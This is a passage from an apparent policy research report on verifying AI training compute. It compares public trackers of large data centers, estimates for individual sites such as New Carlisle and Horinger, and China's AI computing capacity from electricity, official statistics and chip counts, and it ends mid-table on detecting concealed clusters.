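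In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even detailed power readings from inside a data center could not yet reliably identify its workloads. The 2026 studies weaken that conclusion for single chips and undisguised work, but have not overturned it for a whole site. Harack and colleagues still expect that states could verify rules on data-center computing after about five years of serious effort. Their plan relies mainly on special monitoring hardware and a jointly trusted data center, and uses power records to check whether the list of declared sites is complete.

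### Owners and users

Even if a meter showed that a site was training, the verifier might attribute the work to the wrong company. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic rents all of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to rent part of Colossus 2, for a total of up to $15 billion a year. A verifier who attributed both sites entirely to SpaceX would overestimate SpaceX's training capacity and underestimate Anthropic's.

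Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five large developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
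| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, but estimates for their AI labs vary widely because it is unclear how much of it the labs receive. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its Gemini models. Meta uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Training the models that do this, which are also large, could produce the same pulses in electricity use as training a chatbot.

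The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the world's working total at about 16 million if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of that total, so a large AI site could easily belong to someone else.

These totals cover research, training and inference together. Epoch AI gives a split only for OpenAI, which in 2025 used about half its computing for research and training and the rest for inference. In 2024 the share for research and training was higher, but most of that went to experiments and other research rather than the final runs that produce finished models. If the same was true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing, or under about 440,000 H100-equivalents.

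This company-wide average is a poor guide to any one site, because OpenAI could devote one campus entirely to training and another to running ChatGPT.

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company may also be able to give a verifier evidence. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a customer who rents chips and an operator who controls the hardware. A cloud company can take readings that its customer cannot easily alter, so it could report a customer that trained without permission. This would not work if the cloud company was helping to hide the training, or if the same company owned and used the chips. The rental contract would identify the customer, but the customer might be training the model for someone else.

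## How complete and accurate is public tracking of large AI sites?

Someone outside government who wants to know what a site holds usually has to start from published estimates. Only a handful of organizations make them, and they often borrow from one another.

### Who tracks the sites

Epoch AI's open database listed 99 sites in late November 2026, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It includes dated estimates for each site and the evidence behind them.

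SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a much larger model, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, to cloud companies, chipmakers and investors. The firm says it covers more than 5,000 facilities, tracked through property records, permits, electricity use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Customers get an Excel workbook with quarterly updates. SemiAnalysis also says the model splits the power that OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building into training and inference. That split would be very useful to a verifier, but SemiAnalysis doesn't explain its method in the advertisement, and outsiders can't check the result.

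Suppliers' accounts are another source. SemiAnalysis (2025) worked out that xAI made up 1,140 MW of the 1,700 MW order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. At the time, only about 460 MW was running or under construction.

Cleanview tracks sites that generate their own power. In May 2026, it estimated that Colossus 2 had about 1,300 MW of generating capacity, which would support roughly 930 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI's figure was about 900 MW. The two presumably counted the same turbines, so their agreement mainly shows that they counted carefully.

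The Federation of American Scientists has published a guide to reading satellite images of data centers. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an independent check on it. One case study follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation judged that the steel was still incomplete in August. Khazna had meanwhile moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

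Journalists often find sites first. Epoch AI, for example, learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. It also finds some sites by accident, as when its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

### New Carlisle, from discovery to estimate

Amazon announced its New Carlisle site in Indiana, and the head of its cloud business discussed it in an interview. Working out how much of the site was running at any time was harder than learning that it existed.

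Satellite images date the first land clearing to February 2024. Epoch AI also had an air permit application, which covers the backup generators. Its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives this timeline:

| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | Roofs complete for over five months |
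| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | Roofs complete for over seven months, generators apparently finished |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar stage |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Five months after the roofs, plus four for unfinished equipment |

Only the first row has outside confirmation. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud chief said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings. That supports the size but not the June start date.

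The capacity in the last row is a calculation. The latest high-resolution image, from June 3, 2026, shows the equipment around Buildings 17 and 18 still under construction. On June 11, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach this capacity on June 21, but it later added four months to that projection. Nobody appears to have published an observation of the two buildings running.

The computing figure for Buildings 17 and 18 also depends on an assumption about their chips. They add about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 750 in the older buildings. The next 14 buildings have the same ratio as Buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI assumes those 14 use the newer Trainium3, although its summary of the site names only Trainium2. If Buildings 17 and 18 use Trainium2 instead, the site's total is about 4% too high.

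### What share of the world's chips the database covers

When Epoch AI launched its database of large AI sites in November 2025, the 13 sites it covered held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites holding 44%. Epoch AI estimates the share for December 3 at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Nobody has a list of all the world's AI chips, so the calculation compares the tracked sites with sales:

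coverage = computing capacity of tracked sites in operation ÷ computing capacity of all chips sold up to three months earlier

Epoch AI estimated that its sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. The three-month gap allows for delivery and installation. The share rose to 44% by September, probably more because the team was quickly adding existing sites than because of new construction.

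The sales total is an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, which Epoch AI does not expect to matter much, and includes any chips that owners have retired or left in storage. The assumed installation time makes a bigger difference. If chips took six months to start work instead of three, the March total would be about 16 million and coverage would be 32%.

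Errors at individual sites can't explain such a wide interval. Epoch AI expects its computing estimate for an ordinary site to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. Independent errors of this size would largely cancel across 99 sites, leaving the total within about 10% of the truth. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from the sales total or from assumptions shared by many sites, such as which chips a company was installing in a given year, and adding more sites will not remove it.

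Coverage of the very largest sites is probably much higher than 46%, because Epoch AI looks for those first. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the sites that have held the size record since 2024, but thinks it has probably missed at least one.

The chips outside the database matter more in a search for undeclared training. In March, they amounted to about 15 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over six months needs only about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the chips Epoch AI had not located could have carried out more than a thousand such runs at once. Most were presumably doing ordinary commercial work in ordinary data centers, but public tracking could not confirm that.

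### Why two trackers ranked New Carlisle differently

At the start of 2026, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared two rankings of the biggest AI sites. Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis placed it fourth.

Part of the difference is that Epoch AI was forecasting when sites would pass a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis was ranking them by size. The trackers had similar figures for New Carlisle. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, which draws partly on SemiAnalysis, also ranks it fourth, with 420 to 500 MW in operation. Epoch AI's 398 MW of IT power for the first seven buildings corresponds to about 480 MW of facility power, and *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives 525 MW for the same buildings.

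The other reason is that the trackers define a site differently. SemiAnalysis groups campuses that share a fast network, so its top two entries are Google's clusters around Columbus, Ohio, and around Omaha and Council Bluffs. Epoch AI generally groups buildings only if they are within about 10 km of each other, so it splits these clusters into separate sites.

Combining Epoch AI's figures for nearby sites does not fully close the gap. Google's sites at Columbus and New Albany had about 350,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, fewer than the 471,000 at New Carlisle. Its sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs had about 237,000. They would need about 280 MW at Google Omaha's current ratio of power to computing capacity, but Neowin reports more than 500 MW for AI alone at the cluster. The difference may be because Epoch AI mostly leaves out facilities that opened before 2024, and Google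 was already using the cluster heavily for AI by then.

SemiAnalysis' grouping is more useful for estimating the largest model a company could train, because linked campuses can share a training run. Inspectors need to know what is at each address, so Epoch AI's grouping is more useful to them.

Trackers can also seem to agree when they are measuring different things. Neowin lists Colossus 1 at about 300 MW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 MW, only 13% more. But Epoch AI's figure covers only IT power. If Neowin's figure is for the whole facility, it implies only about 214 MW for the computers, and Epoch AI's figure is nearly 60% higher.

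### Forecasts from November 2025

At its launch, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The last column below uses its later estimates of facility power or, where it gives no facility figure, its estimates of IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
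| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 760–890 MW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810–950 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five sites reached a gigawatt late or have yet to reach it, and the typical delay is at least four months. Fairwater Atlanta may never reach a gigawatt, since Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives its IT power as 636 MW and the summary projects no increase. Shorter-term forecasts were also too optimistic. 3DTested (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt by May, a forecast that was about a month too early. In June Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would have a million H100-equivalents by October 1, but its late-November figure was 770,000.

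The bias arises partly because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. A central estimate would therefore be a few months later.

The forecasts of size were better. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its latest estimate is 1,475,000. It now expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be completed in the second quarter of 2028 instead of September 2027, with a capacity of 4.5 million H100-equivalents instead of about 5 million.

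This test is lenient because Epoch AI supplied both the forecasts and most of the later figures. Epoch expects its dates for record-holding sites to be accurate to within three months 80% of the time, so the two-month delay at New Carlisle could be a dating error. The delays at Abilene are better established, because Oracle confirmed how many buildings it had delivered.

### How fast the largest site is growing

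The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Prometheus in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten records. When it varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from a factor of 2.3 to 5.1, or a doubling every five to ten months.

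The power record has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The annual growth factor for computing is about 1.4 times that, so computing per megawatt at the record sites has risen by roughly 40% a year. This is close to the measured improvement in chips, as expected, because Epoch AI usually calculates computing from power and chip efficiency.

Colossus 2 partly tests the computing trend, because its latest expansion came after Epoch AI fitted the trend line. Extending the line to late November gives about 1.43 million H100-equivalents, within 4% of the current estimate for the site. But Epoch AI expects a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects a return to the trend, which is less well supported. Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, would be about 30% below the line, and Epoch AI has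 since cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, the other large site the forecast relied on.

Training runs need not grow with the record, because the buildings at a site may not even share a network.

### Which sites the trackers are likely to miss

Epoch AI includes sites that should reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Even so, most of its sites are American. Permit documents are harder to obtain for foreign sites, so those sites are more likely to be missing and their future size is harder to predict.

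Smaller sites are harder to find anywhere, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could hold a significant amount of computing. Its searches begin mostly with announcements, news, social media and other databases, so it may miss a site that nobody has mentioned. Satellite images alone may not reveal these sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even a hyperscale building can look too generic to identify if the analyst doesn't already know where it is. Sharp, recent images also cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, so searching a whole country is expensive.

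The same guide responds to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal too little about chips and power use to track the spread of computing. The guide's author agrees that images can't show the chips but considers them useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Images can reveal some of the indoor layout before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

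The greatest weakness of public tracking as a means of verification is that it has relied on companies with little reason to hide. Many want investors, customers and potential employees to know how much computing they have, so they name sites, correct wrong estimates and sometimes give the exact number of chips. A state concealing a forbidden project would disclose none of this and might make false statements. The accuracy of public tracking in Indiana or Texas therefore overstates how accurate it would be against a determined evader.

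### The case for publishing the data

AI developers and cloud companies often keep their rental arrangements secret for commercial reasons, so it can be harder to find out who uses a site than how big it is. Public trackers weaken that secrecy, but competitors can already buy much of the same information from SemiAnalysis.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many people lack. Epoch AI argues that construction is an early sign of how quickly the capacity to develop AI is growing.

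Public images have helped enforce rules in at least one case. After aerial photographs revealed the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1, residents complained and xAI began removing them, though its new substations had also reduced the need for them. By October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image, within the permitted limit of 15.

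## What do electricity and data-center statistics show about China's training compute?

China matters as much as the United States for any limit on AI development, but outsiders know much less about its sites. Its companies publish less, and US export controls give anyone who has bought restricted chips a reason to keep quiet. An analyst can estimate the country's AI computing from its electricity use, from the capacity totals its government announces, or by adding up individual sites, and can check the result against counts of the chips China has made, bought and smuggled.

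### National electricity use

One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, it comes to an average load of 114 MW, so 10 TWh of AI computing a year means about 1,142 MW. The computing capacity this supports depends on the chips. With the ratios for Huawei's Horinger site and for Stargate Abilene, the results are:

1,142 MW × 476 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 0.54 million H100-equivalents

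1,142 MW × 1,240 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

These ratios apply to IT power capacity, so the results must be corrected down for PUE and up for average draw. China's average PUE was 1.42 in mid-2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). If sites draw 70% of capacity on average, the two corrections nearly cancel (1.42 × 0.7 = 0.99).

China's National Energy Administration announced a national total in May 2026. 廖 (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports it as 170 TWh for all computing centers in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. That is an average load of 19.4 GW. The missing number is the share that went to AI. The announcement did not include it, and the result depends heavily on what an analyst assumes:

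| Assumed AI share | AI electricity | H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio | H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 TWh | 0.9 million | 2.4 million |
| 20% | 34 TWh | 1.8 million | 4.8 million |
| 40% | 68 TWh | 3.7 million | 9.6 million |

Horinger's ratio is the better guide, because few Chinese sites can have chips as efficient as Abilene's. Some get even less computing power per megawatt than Horinger. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site in Wuhu, where nearly half the chips are H20s, imply only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

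Even the 170 TWh is open to dispute. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI* projects that China's data centers will use about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170%. That implies about 103 TWh in 2024 and 278 TWh in 2030. The Chinese administration expects 800 TWh in 2030, nearly three times as much. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for the whole world that year, so the two bodies either count different facilities or expect very different growth. Definitions have probably changed within China too, since Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites a Chinese report that put consumption at 200 TWh in 2020, more than the administration's figure for 2025.

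Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-center power capacity also vary, by a factor of 15. Their own count, for SemiAnalysis, is over 24 GW at more than 1,000 facilities. Energy Connects' *Rystad* reports a consultancy's estimate of 32 GW at the end of 2025. An average load of 19.4 GW would be a plausible 61% of the consultancy's total. It would be 81% of SemiAnalysis' total, which is too high for a country with many half-empty data centers, unless the 24 GW covers only IT power.

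A single training run would not show up in any of these totals. Ascend chips running at one third of their 16-bit peak would need about 57 MW of facility power to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. The run would use 0.25 TWh, or 0.15% of the reported 170 TWh.

### Official computing capacity

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regularly announces the country's "intelligent computing capacity", the combined speed of its AI chips, in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). Ordinary processors belong to a separate category, "basic" computing power, as in a Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

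Two of its figures are widely cited. At a conference in Datong in August 2025, a vice minister announced 788 EFLOPS as of the end of June. Another vice minister announced 1,882 EFLOPS on April 21, 2026. News reports often attach that number to April, but Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) dates it to the end of March. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a newer figure of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026.

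CGTN (2026) specifies that the March total is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the totals convert as follows:

| End of | EFLOPS | Source of the figure | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
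| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |

The December figure comes from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and the last one from Internet Info Agency (2026). All figures in the table are assumed to be for 16-bit computation, although only the March one is labeled that way. Like the H100, the main AI chips in China are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the last column is comparable with H100-equivalents elsewhere.

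Two official bodies thus differ by only 10% for the same date, but the growth in the ministry's figures is strange. The ministry had reported 748 EFLOPS for March 2025, so reported capacity grew by 5% in the next three months and then by 139% in the nine after that. China installed many chips in that period, but such a large jump suggests that the ministry also began counting machines it had previously left out. The increase of 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026 is hard to explain by new chips alone. It equals the combined speed of about 790,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 of those chips in total by the end of March.

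Comparing the official total with other statistics can be seriously misleading. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the 1,882 EFLOPS with China's computers on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Owners choose whether to enter that ranking, and it uses a test in 64-bit arithmetic, so most of the AI chips in the official total would never appear on it, and the gap is not evidence of a hidden reserve. A national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 is also easy to misread. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the target in 32-bit arithmetic, so China did not beat it fivefold when it reported 1,590 EFLOPS.

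The official totals add up the peak speeds of chips that serve users as well as chips that train models, and the announcements don't break them down by owner or chip type. The most useful figure for a verifier may be the number of facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and negotiators could start by asking for a list of them. The ministry counted 52 such facilities in June 2026, up from the 42 that the energy administration reported for 2025.

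### Huawei's Horinger site

The Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is an example of what outsiders can learn about a single Chinese site. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates their combined IT power at 286 MW.

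The published figure for the site is much lower, at 170 MW, partly because only three of the buildings seem to be running. One sign of operation is colored fringes around fan blades in satellite images, which appear when a fan is turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI found these fringes on the first building in June 2025, on another in May 2026 and on a third in August. The first building also had condensed vapor above its towers in March 2026, and the second had cars parked in front. The fourth building has shown no such signs. A local government notice recorded its completion in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start up in December.

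Epoch AI also lowers its power estimate for every building to 76% of what the cooling could support, because that is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This step is less well supported than the dating, because the area includes other data centers and Huawei might fill its AI halls faster than its neighbors fill theirs. If the three halls were full, the site would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents.

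Cottier and Bye then matched each building's start date to the chips Huawei was selling about four months earlier. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March, which is believable for one of Huawei's biggest sites.

This gave Horinger about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The share falls to 5.5% with Epoch AI's later figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Horinger's fourth building would bring it back to 7%.

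Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, publishes its own total for computing capacity, which 廉 (2026) puts at more than 125 EFLOPS. AI capacity makes up 96% of that, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The article attributes the growth in capacity to the five-year plan that ended in 2025. Epoch AI's timeline lists only 19,000 H100-equivalents at the Huawei campus when the plan ended, so most of the city's AI chips must have been in other buildings, unless the city exaggerated.

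### Other large sites

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and thought only two sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's Wuhu campus and VNET's site in Ulanqab, which, like Horinger, is in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's revised figure of 53,000 H100-equivalents would put Wuhu about a third below Horinger. If the VNET site is about as large as Horinger, the three sites together have around 215,000 H100-equivalents.

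Larger campuses are under construction. For *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured one in Ulanqab that is being built for two internet companies, with up to 800 MW of planned IT power. The developer delivered the first 120 MW within a year. With the same chips as Horinger, the full campus would have about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the model developer DeepSeek plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in another Inner Mongolian site. They would add only about 75,000 H100-equivalents, because each 950DT has less than half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

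Reports also attribute a 1 GW site to Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The reported figure is weak evidence by itself, but if it refers to IT power and the site has the same mix of chips as Horinger, it would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third as many as Colossus 2. Filling it would take around 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 70% of all those Huawei had sold by March. A building of that size could be finished long before anyone could get enough chips to fill it.

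AI capacity is also hard to estimate at older campuses that house both AI chips and ordinary cloud servers. Alibaba has run data centers at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, for years. In 2022 it announced 12 EFLOPS of AI computing there, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. That figure is too old to describe the campus today, and the campus's total power would not show how many AI chips Alibaba has added, because it includes power used by the cloud servers.

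Floor area is also a poor guide to training compute. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a visit to Sugon 8000, a cluster in Zhengzhou that fits 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in a hall of about 2,000 square meters.

### Chip counts and rented capacity

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* skips buildings and counts chips by how China obtained them:

| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
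|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented or owned abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article also estimates a total of about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. This agreement gives the estimate some support, though ChinaTalk is sure of the total only to within an order of magnitude. The range in the table may be too wide. Its ends are close to the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, which assumes that all four guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

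The smuggling estimate is the least stable part of the count of chips inside China. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. Its simulation for 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents, which rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The 2025 estimate deserves little weight because one news story raised it by 30%.

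The three domestic rows add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the official figure of 1.9 million for March 2026. The agreement may be partly luck, because the official figure could leave out smuggled chips that their owners prefer not to report and include old graphics cards that ChinaTalk did not count. Still, the two methods have little in common, so their agreement makes a total of around 2 million inside China fairly credible. The three large sites above would account for only about 12% of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, so adding up known sites gives a very low minimum.

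An analyst can also estimate the missing AI share of electricity from a chip count. At Horinger's ratio, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would use about 33 TWh a year, roughly a fifth of China's data-center total. But using that share to calculate the number of chips from electricity data would be circular, since it would only return the original count.

The last row of ChinaTalk's table does not appear in Chinese electricity statistics because the chips are in places like Johor in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, gives a similar figure of 1 million H100-equivalents of remote access in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 GW overseas by 2029, twice as much as in 2026, not counting the chips they rent from Western clouds. Nobody outside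 the cloud companies can check these numbers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if providers track the amount, they don't publish it.

The forecast for 2027 may already be out of date, because the US government moved in November to block both chip smuggling and the rental of Nvidia chips in data centers just outside China (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

### Can abundant power make up for weaker chips?

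China used 10.4 trillion kWh (10,400 TWh) of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States (Zheng, 2026, *China's power usage hits 10 trillion kWh milestone in 2025*). Some observers think this could offset its disadvantage in chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that the growth in supply could help China narrow the gap, and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, says electricity may be one of the biggest deciding factors. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) argues that Huawei's 384-chip system performs 2.6 times fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but that a country with plenty of power can accept this lower efficiency. Chinese builders also routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under a year.

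The argument is right about electricity. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take about 3.1 GW of IT power. Running that load all year would use around 27 TWh, less than 0.3% of China's supply.

It would also take about 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by March 2026. Ample electricity lets an owner run inefficient chips but does not increase the supply of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each AI chip, currently limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. By then, the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more.

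SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, but the dies would not help without memory to go with them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates the gap between Huawei and Nvidia when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Starting from Somala and Bye's ratio, that increase would give Huawei four times Nvidia's present output, so the claim holds only if Nvidia's output grows more than eightfold by then.

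Chip supply, rather than power, seems to be limiting China's training compute for now. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in Chinese data centers alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot meet demand at home. If power were the limit, there would be spare chips with no data centers to house them. Software adds to the problem, since Blablová and Rahman found Chinese chip software unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer Western chips when they could get them.

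The spare power would matter if China obtained more chips. The CFR article considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. H200s are about as fast as H100s, and three million of them would need roughly 4.4 GW of IT power. Owners could install many of them in existing halls with empty racks, so China's computing capacity would rise sharply with little new construction visible in satellite images.

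### How much could one training run use?

Suppose Huawei gave all of Horinger's present capacity to one model for 90 days. The Ascend 910s would probably train at 16 bits, so at 30% of their 16-bit peak they would complete:

81,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and the site would need more than 14 months to match that estimate. A smaller cluster could still train a large model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those were 910Cs, they could do almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Training a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP even if the model uses every parameter for each token, so the claim is arithmetically possible.

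Linking Horinger, Wuhu and the VNET site would raise the 90-day total to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount used to train Grok 4. But the sites have different owners and chips, and the H20s at Wuhu are better suited to inference. It would be simpler for one company to use its own chips. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity. If it also had a fifth of the country's AI chips, it would have 360,000 H100-equivalents, but they would be spread over many buildings and used to serve the 345 million monthly users of its Doubao chatbot. If ByteDance followed OpenAI's pattern and gave no more than a quarter of its computing to final training runs, at most 90,000 H100-equivalents would be available for those runs.

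A reasonable guess is therefore that a single training run in China could use 50,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents today, or about 3–11% of the 1.8 million in the country. The government could gather more if it were willing to interrupt commercial services, but it would have to make several kinds of chips work together across many sites.

The largest Chinese training run might take place outside China. ChinaTalk doubts that companies could use overseas chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between countries. The delay would matter little if the whole run took place in one foreign data center and only the finished model were sent to China. A single overseas cluster of new Nvidia chips could outperform Horinger while using much less power, and its electricity use would appear in the host country's statistics.

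## Could a training cluster's power use pass unnoticed among industrial or shared loads?

A single training run would be too small to notice in the electricity total of a country like China, so a verifier looking for an undeclared cluster has to search site by site. A 100 MW cluster is hard to overlook, but a 1 MW cluster draws about as much power as a large hospital, so a verifier could not tell the two apart by the amount of power alone.

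### What stands out at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten assess how well physical evidence works at four sizes, allowing about 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
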